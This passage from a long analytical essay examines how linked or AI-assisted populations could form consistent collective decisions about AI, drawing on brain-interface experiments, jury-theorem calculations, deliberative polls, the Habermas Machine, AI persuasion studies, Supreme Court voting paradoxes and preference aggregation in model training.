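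|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89% | 43% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 91% | 54% |
| Votes weighted by brain signals | 91% | 68% |
| Votes weighted by both | 93% | 63% |

When the AI was right, the majority was right 99 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right less than half the time, and teams of eight did slightly worse than teams of two. This is the danger, described earlier, of linking everyone to the same AI.

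Using brain signals recovered part of the loss. Baker and colleagues think this is because the signals were recorded before each person answered and still reflected what the person had seen. But the best individual in a team would have been right 83 percent of the time on the same trials, so the rule still fell well short of identifying the right person to follow.

These systems also have to learn which brain signals accompany correct answers, so researchers must train them on questions with known answers, such as whether a picture contains a polar bear. They would have no known answers to use for a question such as whether an AI system's benefits justify its release. The system might learn to recognize confidence instead, but that would give confident people more say over what everyone ought to want.

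Other recent work has used small groups and fixed roles. Si, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces*, study which users' signals to pool, because a well-chosen group may perform better and cost less. Selecting members makes sense for finding targets in pictures, but in a population that governs AI it would mean taking away people's votes. Fincham, Betts and Anderson (2026), in *Combining EEG signals from the 2 members of a team*, recorded 21 pairs playing a video game in which one player distracted a fortress and the other shot at it. Software detected the fortress's destruction best when it used both players' signals, but it detected a player's death best from that player's signals alone.

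*A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm* (Li, Bian and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment in which eight healthy volunteers worked in pairs to steer small drones using hand gestures and flashing lights. A computer decoded their commands from brain and muscle signals with 89 percent accuracy. Separate commands controlled the drones' movement and formation. The pairs followed a script, so they had no decisions to disagree about.

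Nobody seems to have gone far beyond linking three people. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, still presents BrainNet as the example of several people collaborating through linked brains. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes an "Internet of Brains" that is still only a concept, and predicts that future mobile networks will make it practical.

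### Disagreement, which the experiments leave out

The participants in these experiments always shared a goal, whether a high score, a drink of water or a correctly identified helmet. They faced one question at a time, or a series whose logic the experimenters had built into the computer. The experimenters also chose how to combine the signals, and no participant could vote to change that.

The results therefore have little bearing on whether a linked population could form one consistent will. They show that a computer can combine signals from several brains and sometimes get a better answer than one brain would. Ana, Ben and Cleo have a different problem, because each of them has a sensible set of answers but their combined votes are inconsistent. Even if BrainNet had carried their votes without error, the group would still have judged the system safe and useful but refused to release it.

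An experiment on this would be fairly easy to design, even with today's equipment. Researchers could give groups of three the release questions, pay the members for different outcomes, and let some groups communicate through a brain link and others by keyboard. If the linked groups contradicted themselves less often, that would be the first direct evidence that augmentation helps. But the keyboard groups would have a large advantage if the links were as slow as BrainNet's.

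### What someone could do with the link

In all these experiments, people's signals passed through a computer that the researchers controlled. In a linked population, the interface operator would control that computer, unless an intruder took it over. *Decentralising the Self* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2024) discusses the risks, mostly through imagined cases. The experiments make several of those cases more concrete.

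An operator could read more than people's votes. The pooled-signal systems estimate, without asking people, how likely they are to be wrong, and a similar system might reveal who was wavering before a vote on AI. A faction with that information would know whom to pressure. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that on today's internet a few technology companies would probably store such data on their own servers, and might own some of it.

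Whoever ran the link could also alter votes, as BrainNet's software did. A sender in BrainNet watched a cursor move towards "yes" or "no" on their own screen, and the software reversed the answer only afterwards, so the sender saw no sign of the change. In the earlier group of 100 people, 21 had to agree to lie to stop a release under the premise-based rule, whereas an operator could change 21 answers without anyone's agreement.

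Signals sent into the brain could also let someone else influence what a person thinks or does. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg’s Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface* (2019), a person's brain signals steered a rat that had electrodes in its brain. Lyreskog and colleagues ask whether an idea would still be someone's own if another party could manipulate or censor their ability to have it. The human experiments have not come close to that kind of control. BrainNet's receivers saw flashes of light and decided for themselves how to respond. But an interface fast enough to merge a person with an AI would have to send far richer signals into the brain, and its users might find it harder to tell which thoughts had come from outside.

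Hidden weights may be the easiest kind of interference to excuse. Lyreskog and colleagues imagine a network that secretly gives some participants' preferences more influence than others'. The pooled-signal systems already change each person's weight from one decision to the next, for good reasons. Suppose Ana votes for release with a weight of 0.9, while Ben and Cleo vote against it with weights of 0.4 each, so release wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If Ben and Cleo complain, the operator can reply that Ana's brain signals showed greater confidence, and they can't check this without access to her data and the software.

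Finally, an operator could withhold the connection. A faulty update or a suspended account might keep someone out of a vote, and if the population voted every minute, a one-minute outage would be enough to do so. Withholding information could be just as effective as blocking votes, since someone who never received the results of a failed safety test might honestly vote that the system was safe.

BrainNet's receivers learned to give less weight to an unreliable sender, but the software had falsified more than half of that sender's messages, and the receivers soon found out the correct answers. An attacker who altered one vote in a thousand, and only when the result was close, would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

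### Spreading out control of the link

The simplest protection is to keep a device off the internet. Some brain implants, such as those that stimulate the brain to treat disease, work without a connection. However, a device that never connects to a network can't link billions of people. Jiang and colleagues expect a cloud server to carry signals between brains all over the world, and that server would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to control the linked population's decisions.

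Some researchers propose replacing the central server with a blockchain, a record that many computers hold copies of, with incentives that make it extremely expensive to falsify. Each participant would have a digital identifier and a secret key, and would choose which data to share. Lyreskog and colleagues explain that no company could then block people from their own data, and that the data would survive the destruction of several servers. Programs called smart contracts could carry out agreed rules automatically, without an intermediary who could interfere.

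For a population that directed AI, this would help most against tampering after the vote. If everyone could read the record and the program that counted the votes, an operator could not quietly delete votes or give Ana's more weight, which is an improvement on a private server.

The blockchain would do much less against tampering before the vote reached the record. If the implant's software misread Ben's signal, or someone had altered it, the blockchain would preserve the wrong answer. Ben could check his recorded vote on a separate device, but if he could also prove to others how he had voted, someone could bribe or coerce him into voting their way. Somebody also has to write the program and its updates. Most people can't read code, so they would depend on the few who can.

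Lyreskog and colleagues also have doubts about who could be held responsible for what a linked group does. They imagine a network of people that discovers a cheap alternative to penicillin and then, continuing the same line of thought, a biological weapon. Nobody can hold the participants responsible if their identifiers are anonymous. If the identifiers can be traced to real people, investigators can see who took part and when, but perhaps not who understood what the group was doing or contributed much to it. Responsibility would be easier to divide in a population that only casts votes, because each vote is cast by one person.

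Anonymity creates a different problem for voting. Lyreskog and colleagues note that one person can hold several identifiers, which helps privacy but would let that person vote several times. To prevent this, someone would have to confirm that each identifier belonged to a different living human, and that verifier could invent voters or reject real ones. People might also leave their keys with a company for convenience, and the company could then vote in their place. Some custodians described in a later section did this with their users' holdings.

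## Experiments on groups that deliberate, vote and take advice from AI

A secure link would deliver people's answers unaltered, but the group's decision would be only as good as those answers. Researchers can study how people form their answers by having ordinary people without implants discuss a question, vote on it or take advice from an AI.

### When a large group is wiser than its members

In an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, about 800 people at an English agricultural fair estimated the weight of an ox. Their median estimate was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The average person was much further off, as Dietrich and List point out.

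Condorcet explained in the eighteenth century why this can happen with yes-or-no questions. His jury theorem assumes that everyone has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Now suppose that in one case out of ten, something such as a faulty test report misleads everyone at once and cuts each person's accuracy from 60 percent to 40 percent. The table compares the two situations.

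| Group size | Majority right, errors statistically independent | Majority right, everyone misled in one case out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | just under 90% |

The last column cannot rise above 90 percent at any group size, because in the misleading cases a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Most of the lost accuracy comes from people being wrong at the same time. Individuals are still right 58 percent of the time overall, and if their errors were statistically independent, the majority in a group of 101 would be right about 95 percent of the time.

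Two theorems in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper extend these calculations to numerical estimates and to several connected questions. Theorem 4, the earlier result about medians, covers the favourable case. Under Theorem 5, larger groups are more reliable but never certain to be right. This theorem requires only that people tend to be competent, meaning that an accuracy some distance above one half is at least as likely as one the same distance below. The example meets this condition, since people are 60 percent accurate nine times as often as they are 40 percent accurate.

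Augmentation could improve people's accuracy. By majority vote, eleven people who are each right 80 percent of the time do slightly better than 101 who are each right 60 percent of the time. But if something misled most of them in one case out of ten, the group would still be right at most 90 percent of the time.

The voting rule also affects what the group decides. Suppose a system is safe enough and useful enough to release, and 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right about its safety and, independently, about its benefits. Under the premise-based rule, they release it about 96 percent of the time. Under the conclusion-based rule, they release it less than 1 percent of the time, because on average only 36 percent of them judge it both safe enough and useful enough.

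But if the system is unsafe and a faulty report cuts everyone's accuracy about safety to 40 percent, the group releases it about 96 percent of the time under the premise-based rule and still almost never under the conclusion-based rule. A group that feared releasing a bad system much more than withholding a good one might reasonably choose the conclusion-based rule, although it would then withhold nearly every good system.

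### What discussion does to disagreement

Discussion can make people better informed, but it makes their errors less independent. It might also help a group by bringing people's preferences closer to the pattern described earlier, in which the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and cycles can't arise.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine deliberative polls to test whether discussion moves people towards this pattern. In a deliberative poll, organizers interview a random sample of people, then bring them together for a weekend to talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. The organizers interview them again at the end.

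The polls asked people to rank three to five options on 13 issues. In Texas, for example, participants discussed where their electricity should come from. They might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Someone who cares mostly about cost would rank coal first, gas second and wind last, and someone who cares mostly about the environment would reverse that order. Both rankings fit the same line, which runs from coal through gas to wind. A ranking with coal first, wind second and gas last would not fit it.

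For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most people and measured what share of participants it fitted.

| Issues | Share who fitted the best line beforehand | Average change after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with little earlier public debate | 49% | +14 points |
| Three with a moderate amount | 31% | +12 points |
| Three with a lot | 75% | −1 point |

The average rise over all 13 issues was 10 points. Agreement on the best option increased on only four issues, but people agreed more about what each choice involved, which is enough to make cycles less likely.

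Learning seems to have been part of the reason. The share rose by an average of 15 points among participants who knew more about the issue at the end, and by 5 among those who knew less. Even on the three issues that had already been debated a lot, it rose by 8 points among the better informed, but fell by 11 among the rest.

List and colleagues think discussion had little effect on those three issues (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and an airport in New Haven) because people had already thought them through. Their figures only weakly support this explanation. If there are three options and nobody is indifferent between any of them, some line always fits at least two thirds of people, so 75 percent is only about a quarter of the way from that minimum to a perfect fit. The seven less familiar issues, with four options each and a minimum of one third, started almost as far along.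 The familiar issues therefore had about as much room to improve as the others, but did not improve.

This matters for the single-agent version because control of AI would probably be one of the most debated issues in the world. The results for well-informed participants are more encouraging, and an interface that helped people learn might reproduce them. But the polls asked people to rank options, and a group like Ana, Ben and Cleo's can contradict itself about a single release even when nobody ranks anything. The participants also had neutral moderators and balanced briefing papers, and someone would have to provide both for eight billion people.

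### Statements that an AI drafts for a group

An AI could do some of the moderators' work much more cheaply. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to do this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings using a voting rule and showed the group the top statements. The participants ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to draft revised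 statements for another vote.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who earned a bonus for writing statements the others liked. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat an experienced negotiator.

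Groups that used the system also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on the two sides of a question, and this gap grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, going from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is roughly equal to one person switching to the larger side in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 percent.

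Reading other people's views alone did not have this effect. In 75 further groups, 372 people rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement stayed the same. But when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, people's views converged about as much as they did with the AI. The effect may therefore depend on good mediation, whether from a human or an AI.

The AI gave weight to the minority's opinions as well as the majority's. Members of the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36 percent.

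Two hundred people chosen to resemble the UK population then discussed nine questions in an online citizens' assembly. Opinion on five of the questions shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, although nine questions are too few to rule out a small bias.

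These results are encouraging for helping large groups find common ground, but they help less with consistency, because the Habermas Machine works on one question at a time. Ana, Ben and Cleo could approve one statement saying that the system is safe, another saying that it is useful and a third opposing its release. All three might also endorse a statement that fairly describes their disagreement. Tessler and colleagues count this as common ground, but it would not help an AI determine whether to release the system.

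The person who sets up such a mediator also has a lot of influence. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's internal procedure as a simulated election, with perhaps 32 statements as candidates. The designer can change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, and an earlier version of the system could consider only the most dissatisfied member. The participants' votes are a safeguard, but they can vote only on the few statements that the system selects using its predictions.

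According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that training a system to maximize consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think people should steer a discussion towards agreement. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation should achieve.

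People may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI helped to run it. Those already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. However, the participants were judging the idea without having seen what such a system could write.

Even willing participants have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. A linked population that voted every few minutes would probably need something similar, and would then depend even more on each person's AI having the same goals as its owner.

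### Collective judgments without a collective agent

Every member of a group can endorse a statement without it being the judgment of a group agent. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) compares AI-drafted statements with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people meet to make recommendations on public policy. An assembly may meet over many weekends for up to nine months. Its members come to see themselves as a group with a common purpose, and they take responsibility for what they propose. No such group forms when people write privately to an AI and it drafts a summary. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the summary is a collective judgment, but not the judgment of a collective agent.

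This fits Pettit's account of group agency. Nobody who contributed to the summary has committed to acting on it, defending it later or keeping the next summary consistent with it.

Assemblies have a different weakness: they depend on sponsors and organizing committees. The organizers choose the experts, the priorities and the pace of debate, and assemblies have rarely managed to redefine the questions they were given. They also reach few people, since typically only 8 to 13 percent of those invited accept. Revel and Pénigaud suggest that an AI that let people write about whatever they liked, and then summarized their views, would depend less on such gatekeepers.

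That is true of the choice of topic, but somebody still has to select the model, write its instructions and decide when to run it. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the researchers used a language model to generate the questions and then vetted them. An interface operator could control a population's summaries the way a committee controls an assembly, and outsiders would find the operator harder to watch than the committee.

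Revel and Pénigaud themselves oppose using such summaries for binding decisions. Voters can understand how officials count votes, but they can't easily check how a language model has weighed thousands of paragraphs, and they can't hold the model responsible for a bad decision. The summaries should instead help people understand one another before they decide by other means.

Some systems already fill in votes that people never cast. Revel and Pénigaud describe Remesh, a platform the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, on which each participant votes on only some of the statements. Software infers the remaining votes with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 percent, so 20 to 25 of every 100 inferred votes would be wrong. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 people thought the system was safe, random errors at this rate would still leave about 60 on that side. If most of the errors went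 against that side, they could reverse the result.

### How strongly AI can persuade people

A mediator looks for common ground, but the same kind of technology can also argue for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

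| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

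The AI apparently had an advantage because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This finding complicates Musk's proposal to let people and AI exchange information much faster. A faster link might help people question an AI's claims, but it would also loosen the limit that kept the AI from being more persuasive than a skilled human. The experiments used only text, and no one knows how much more people could absorb through an implant.

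*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate change in people's political views after talking with an AI remained a month later. It also reports that these conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message, depending on the model.

AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Conversations with AI, which averaged seven minutes, made participants 13 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 20 points more likely in the second. The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who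 had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

Someone could therefore influence a vote without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 450 people favour releasing an AI system, 550 oppose it, and half of each side votes. The release loses by 275 votes to 225. If an assistant raised turnout among supporters from 50% to 70%, the release would win by 315 to 275. Implants that made voting almost effortless might reduce this danger, since most people would already be voting.

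These figures are hard to apply directly to elections, because the participants were paid for their attention and signing a petition takes little effort. Opposing campaigns would also have their own AIs, which might cancel out much of each other's influence. That protection would disappear if everyone relied on one assistant, or if one operator decided which assistants could use the link.

A small drop in each person's accuracy can make a large group's majority much less accurate. If persuasion lowered people's accuracy on some question by 13 points, from 60 to 47 percent, the jury theorem implies that the majority in a group of 101 would be right about 27 percent of the time instead of 98 percent. We can't apply the theorem to the shifts in the table, because they measure agreement, not accuracy.

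### When everyone uses the same assistant

An assistant can also shape a group's views without trying to persuade anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents played a game of describing an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the players formed random pairs, wrote separate descriptions and then saw their partner's description and how similar the two were. Over time, groups tended to settle on a common way of describing the shape.

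| Share of AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions | Which side moved further towards the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | agents, though the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | humans |
| 50% | 0.59 | humans |
| 75% | 0.73 | humans |

Groups with few agents and groups with many agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of descriptions. With few agents, the players used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and about 80 percent of their expressions compared the shape to something familiar. When most players were agents, only 5 percent of expressions did so, and the group described the shape in terms of triangles and squares.

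The agents had this influence partly because they all ran on the same model. Their first descriptions were more alike than the humans' and changed less from round to round. People at first resisted copying partners they thought were AI, but gradually began to copy them as the agents' way of speaking became the norm. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model in groups that were one-third agents, the agents had less influence and the groups agreed more.

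The groups were small. The game also had no wrong answers, so it shows how a common model can produce agreement but not how it can produce shared error. A simple calculation shows how agreement and shared error can arise together. Suppose an assistant is right 90 percent of the time, and each of 101 people either copies it or relies on their own judgment, which is right 60 percent of the time.

| Chance that a person copies the assistant | Each person is right | Majority is right when the assistant is wrong | Majority is right overall |
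|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 63% | 79% | 98% |
| 20% | 66% | 34% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | under 1% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Each person gains by copying the assistant more often, but this makes the group less reliable. In a very large group, once slightly more than one person in six copies the assistant, the majority will almost certainly be wrong whenever the assistant is.

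The mistakes would also look convincing. If half the people copy the assistant, about 70 percent will agree on its wrong answers. When people judge for themselves, typically only 60 percent choose the right answer. A wrong answer could therefore win a larger majority than right answers used to, and nobody could tell from the votes that it was wrong.

If a better assistant were right 99 percent of the time, copying it would be more accurate than relying on the judgment of 101 independent people. But the assistant would then be making the decisions, and questions that depend on what people want might have no correct answer to copy.

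Using several assistants would help if they made different mistakes. Suppose that a large population divided itself equally among three assistants, each right 90 percent of the time, and everyone copied their assistant's answers. If the assistants' errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97 percent of the time. If all three failed on the same questions, the majority would be right only 90 percent of the time. Using different brands of assistant is therefore not enough by itself, since companies that train models on similar data may reproduce the same errors.

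The group could also count answers that people recorded before consulting an assistant, which would preserve some independent judgment on a new question. But if more than a third of an AI's influence on opinions lasts for a month, those answers may still reflect a conversation with an assistant the week before. People whose implants kept them constantly connected to an assistant might have no separate judgment left to record.

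## What happened when courts and AI companies combined many judgments

Keeping people's judgments separate can protect a group from shared mistakes, but it doesn't stop the group from contradicting itself. Courts are a good place to look for these contradictions because judges on many high courts publish their separate reasons as well as their votes.

### A confession and three questions

In 1991, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the murder conviction of Oreste Fulminante. While in prison for another crime, he had told a fellow inmate that he had killed his stepdaughter. The inmate was a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. An Arizona jury convicted Fulminante after hearing this confession and a later one to the informant's future wife, and the judge sentenced him to death. The Arizona Supreme Court then ordered a new trial without the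 first confession.

The U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about three questions: whether the informant had coerced the confession, whether wrongly letting a jury hear a coerced confession can ever be "harmless" (meaning that it clearly made no difference to the verdict), and whether it was harmless in this case. Fulminante would get a new trial if his confession was coerced and either this kind of mistake can never be harmless or this one wasn't.

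| Justices | Coerced? | Can such a mistake be harmless? | Harmless here? | What their own answers imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | keep the conviction |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | keep the conviction |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | keep the conviction |
| Souter | no | yes | no view | keep the conviction |
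| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | keep the conviction, 5–4 |

If each justice had voted on the outcome according to their own answers, the conviction would have stood. But the majority answers to the three questions required a new trial.

Fulminante got his new trial because Justice Kennedy voted against the result of his own analysis. Kennedy thought the confession had not been coerced, which would have been enough to uphold the conviction. But he accepted the contrary finding of five other justices "in the interests of providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court in a death penalty case. He then agreed that admitting the confession was not a harmless error, giving a majority of five for a new trial.

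The Court therefore did what a premise-based rule would have required, although it had no such rule. One justice chose how to count the votes after he knew how the other justices had answered, and his choice decided the case.

### Pigs and interstate trade

Thirty-two years later, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar conflict and reached the opposite result. The case concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around. Most of the affected farms are in other states. Under an older precedent, courts can strike down a state law if its burden on trade between states is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The lower courts had dismissed the producers' case before trial.

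The producers' argument could survive only if the answer to two questions was yes. The first was whether a court can weigh economic costs against benefits such as the humane treatment of animals. The second was whether the producers had described a substantial burden on interstate trade.

| Justices | Can courts weigh these? | Substantial burden? | Producers' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | no | no | dismiss |
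| Barrett | no | yes | dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | yes | no | dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | yes | yes | continue |
| Majority | yes, 6–3 | yes, 5–4 | dismiss, 5–4 |

This time no justice deferred to colleagues. Six justices thought courts could do the weighing. If Barrett had accepted their view, her own view of the burden would have led her to let the case continue, but she voted to dismiss it.

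The law professor David Post, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Voting Paradox Case (Pork Division)*, asks what a lower court should do if New York passes the same law for beef and beef producers sue with the same facts. The beef producers can continue their suit if the court follows the Supreme Court's majority on each question, but they lose, as the pork producers did, if it follows the outcome. Kavanaugh gave his own answer in his separate opinion, which FindLaw reprints. He counted six justices who kept the weighing test, but he treated the four who found no substantial burden as controlling, although five justices had disagreed with them.

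An AI that took instructions from a linked population would have Post's problem whenever a new case resembled an old one. If Ana, Ben and Cleo refuse to release one system while agreeing that it is safe and useful, their AI can't use the record to predict whether they would release the next system like it.

### How often it happens

Before Kennedy, another justice had deferred in this way in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989). The Court had to decide whether a company could make a state share the cost of cleaning up pollution. The company could do so only if an act of Congress allowed such claims against states and the Constitution let Congress allow them. Four justices thought both conditions were met, and three thought neither was. Justice White thought the Constitution permitted the claims but the act did not. Justice Scalia thought the reverse.

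White and Scalia were in the positions of Ben and Cleo. White accepted the majority's reading of the act, Scalia followed his own analysis, and the state lost 5–4. If White had also followed his own analysis, the state would have won 5–4. Rogers (1991) points out in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong* that White spent six pages arguing that the majority was mistaken, then gave no reason for deferring to it.

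Rogers looked for earlier cases in which a justice could have changed the result by deferring on one issue. He found about 150 in which no justice deferred, and six others in which one apparently did. In at least 14 of the 150, every justice had stated a view on both issues, so the conflict was plain. Post and a colleague named the "Tidewater voting paradox" after one of these 14, the 1949 case *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater*.

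The outcome of a case can conflict with the majority's views on the separate issues by much more than a single vote. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), a federal agency had ordered an employer to give unions a list of its workers, relying on a rule it had announced in an earlier case. Six of the nine justices thought the agency had made the rule improperly, and five thought the order was invalid if the rule was improper. Only two justices held both views, so the order survived by seven votes to two.

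These figures don't show how often the Court's answers contradict each other. Rogers counted opportunities to defer, and in most of the 150 cases some justices never answered one of the questions, so nobody can say whether the Court's full set of answers would have been contradictory. But the 14 clear cases show that the problem occurs in practice, even among people who resemble the ideal members of List and Pettit's theorem more than most voters do. The justices are nine trained lawyers who hear the same arguments, read one another's drafts and explain their reasoning in writing.

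Rogers concludes that justices should never vote against their own stated analysis, because the law becomes unpredictable if some of them defer and others don't. Unexplained switching does seem to make the law unpredictable, but the law would be just as predictable if every justice always deferred as if none ever did.

A larger group would have the same difficulty. In the earlier group of 100 people, a majority accepted each premise, but 60 people opposed a release. If 11 of those 60 deferred to the majorities on the premises, as White and Kennedy did, the group would release the system by 51 votes to 49. People can only defer to a majority they know about, and an interface that showed everyone the running totals would let millions of people do so. A population could avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand that everyone or nobody will defer, but that agreement would be a choice between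 the premise-based and the conclusion-based rule.

### Whether a court needs one answer

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who had first described the puzzle, proposed a "metavote" in *The One and the Many* (1993), in which the judges discuss how to count and then vote on the method. They would consider, for instance, whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more, and how serious the consequences are. In *Fulminante*, however, justices who cared mainly about the result could have voted for whichever method produced it, as Ana, Ben and Cleo would.

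Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, argue that a court doesn't have to discard either its vote on the outcome or its majorities on separate issues when the two conflict, because both have effects. The vote on the outcome settles what happens to the parties, and the majorities on the issues guide judges and lawyers in later cases. Rich and Knowlton contrast this with a legislature, which either passes a bill or doesn't, and whose defeated amendments have no legal force. They accept that on a strict reading the court has still been irrational, but they think this matters less for a court than for other groups.

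This is a good account of how courts survive their contradictions, but it depends on someone else resolving them later, using a rule for which opinions count. In the conventional American view, when no single opinion has a majority, only opinions that support the outcome can contribute to a precedent. Canadian courts seem to count dissents too. The difference matters in the pork case, where a majority of all nine justices answered yes to both questions, but most of the five who voted to dismiss answered no, by three to two on the first and four to one on the second.

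A population that directs AI could also keep both kinds of record, and its AI would then have the role of the lower courts. The population could correct the AI as a higher court corrects a lower one, but only by voting again, which would carry the same risk of contradiction.

Some courts avoid the problem by hiding or preventing disagreement. Italian courts don't publish dissents. According to Rich and Knowlton, judges on India's Supreme Court customarily defer to senior colleagues, so most of its decisions are unanimous. This deference produces clear instructions, but it gives a few senior judges most of the influence.

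### How AI developers combine judgments without a vote

AI companies combine many people's judgments whenever they train a model on human feedback. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, people first compare answers, and a program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to give answers scores that predict people's choices. The method assumes one true set of scores, which people report with some random error. When people want different things, Conitzer and colleagues say, the method combines their preferences in an opaque or flawed way.

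Among Ana, Ben and Cleo, medicine beats energy, energy beats space travel and space travel beats medicine. Scores can't form a cycle like this. If the reward model is trained on each comparison equally often, its best fit gives all three projects the same score, which hides both the cycle and the disagreement among the three people.

Suppose the developer collects twice as many comparisons of medicine with energy as of each other pair. The standard way of fitting the scores then ranks medicine first, space travel second and energy last. Nobody has changed their mind, and the developer may not have noticed making a choice about how many comparisons of each pair to collect.

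A second method starts from a written list of principles, which developers call a constitution. In one stage of training, a model repeatedly draws a principle from the list and revises its answer to fit. In another, a model reads several principles and judges which of two answers fits them better, and developers train the reward model on its judgments. Anthropic's researchers wrote the first such list themselves, in what they called "a fairly ad-hoc way".

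### Asking the public for principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI. They chose participants to resemble the U.S. population in age, income and other respects. The organizers wrote an initial set of statements about how an AI should behave. Participants voted on these and could add their own, which the organizers screened before others saw them.

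The voting took place on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. It found two groups, which agreed about most statements. The organizers ranked statements by a measure that rewards support in every group, roughly by multiplying the groups' levels of support, and kept those above a cut-off they had chosen. A statement accepted by 80 percent of each group scores 0.64. One accepted by all of the first group and 60 percent of the second has the same average support but scores 0.60. Statements that divided the groups tended to drop out, so the public constitution contained no answer to many of the questions on which people disagreed most.

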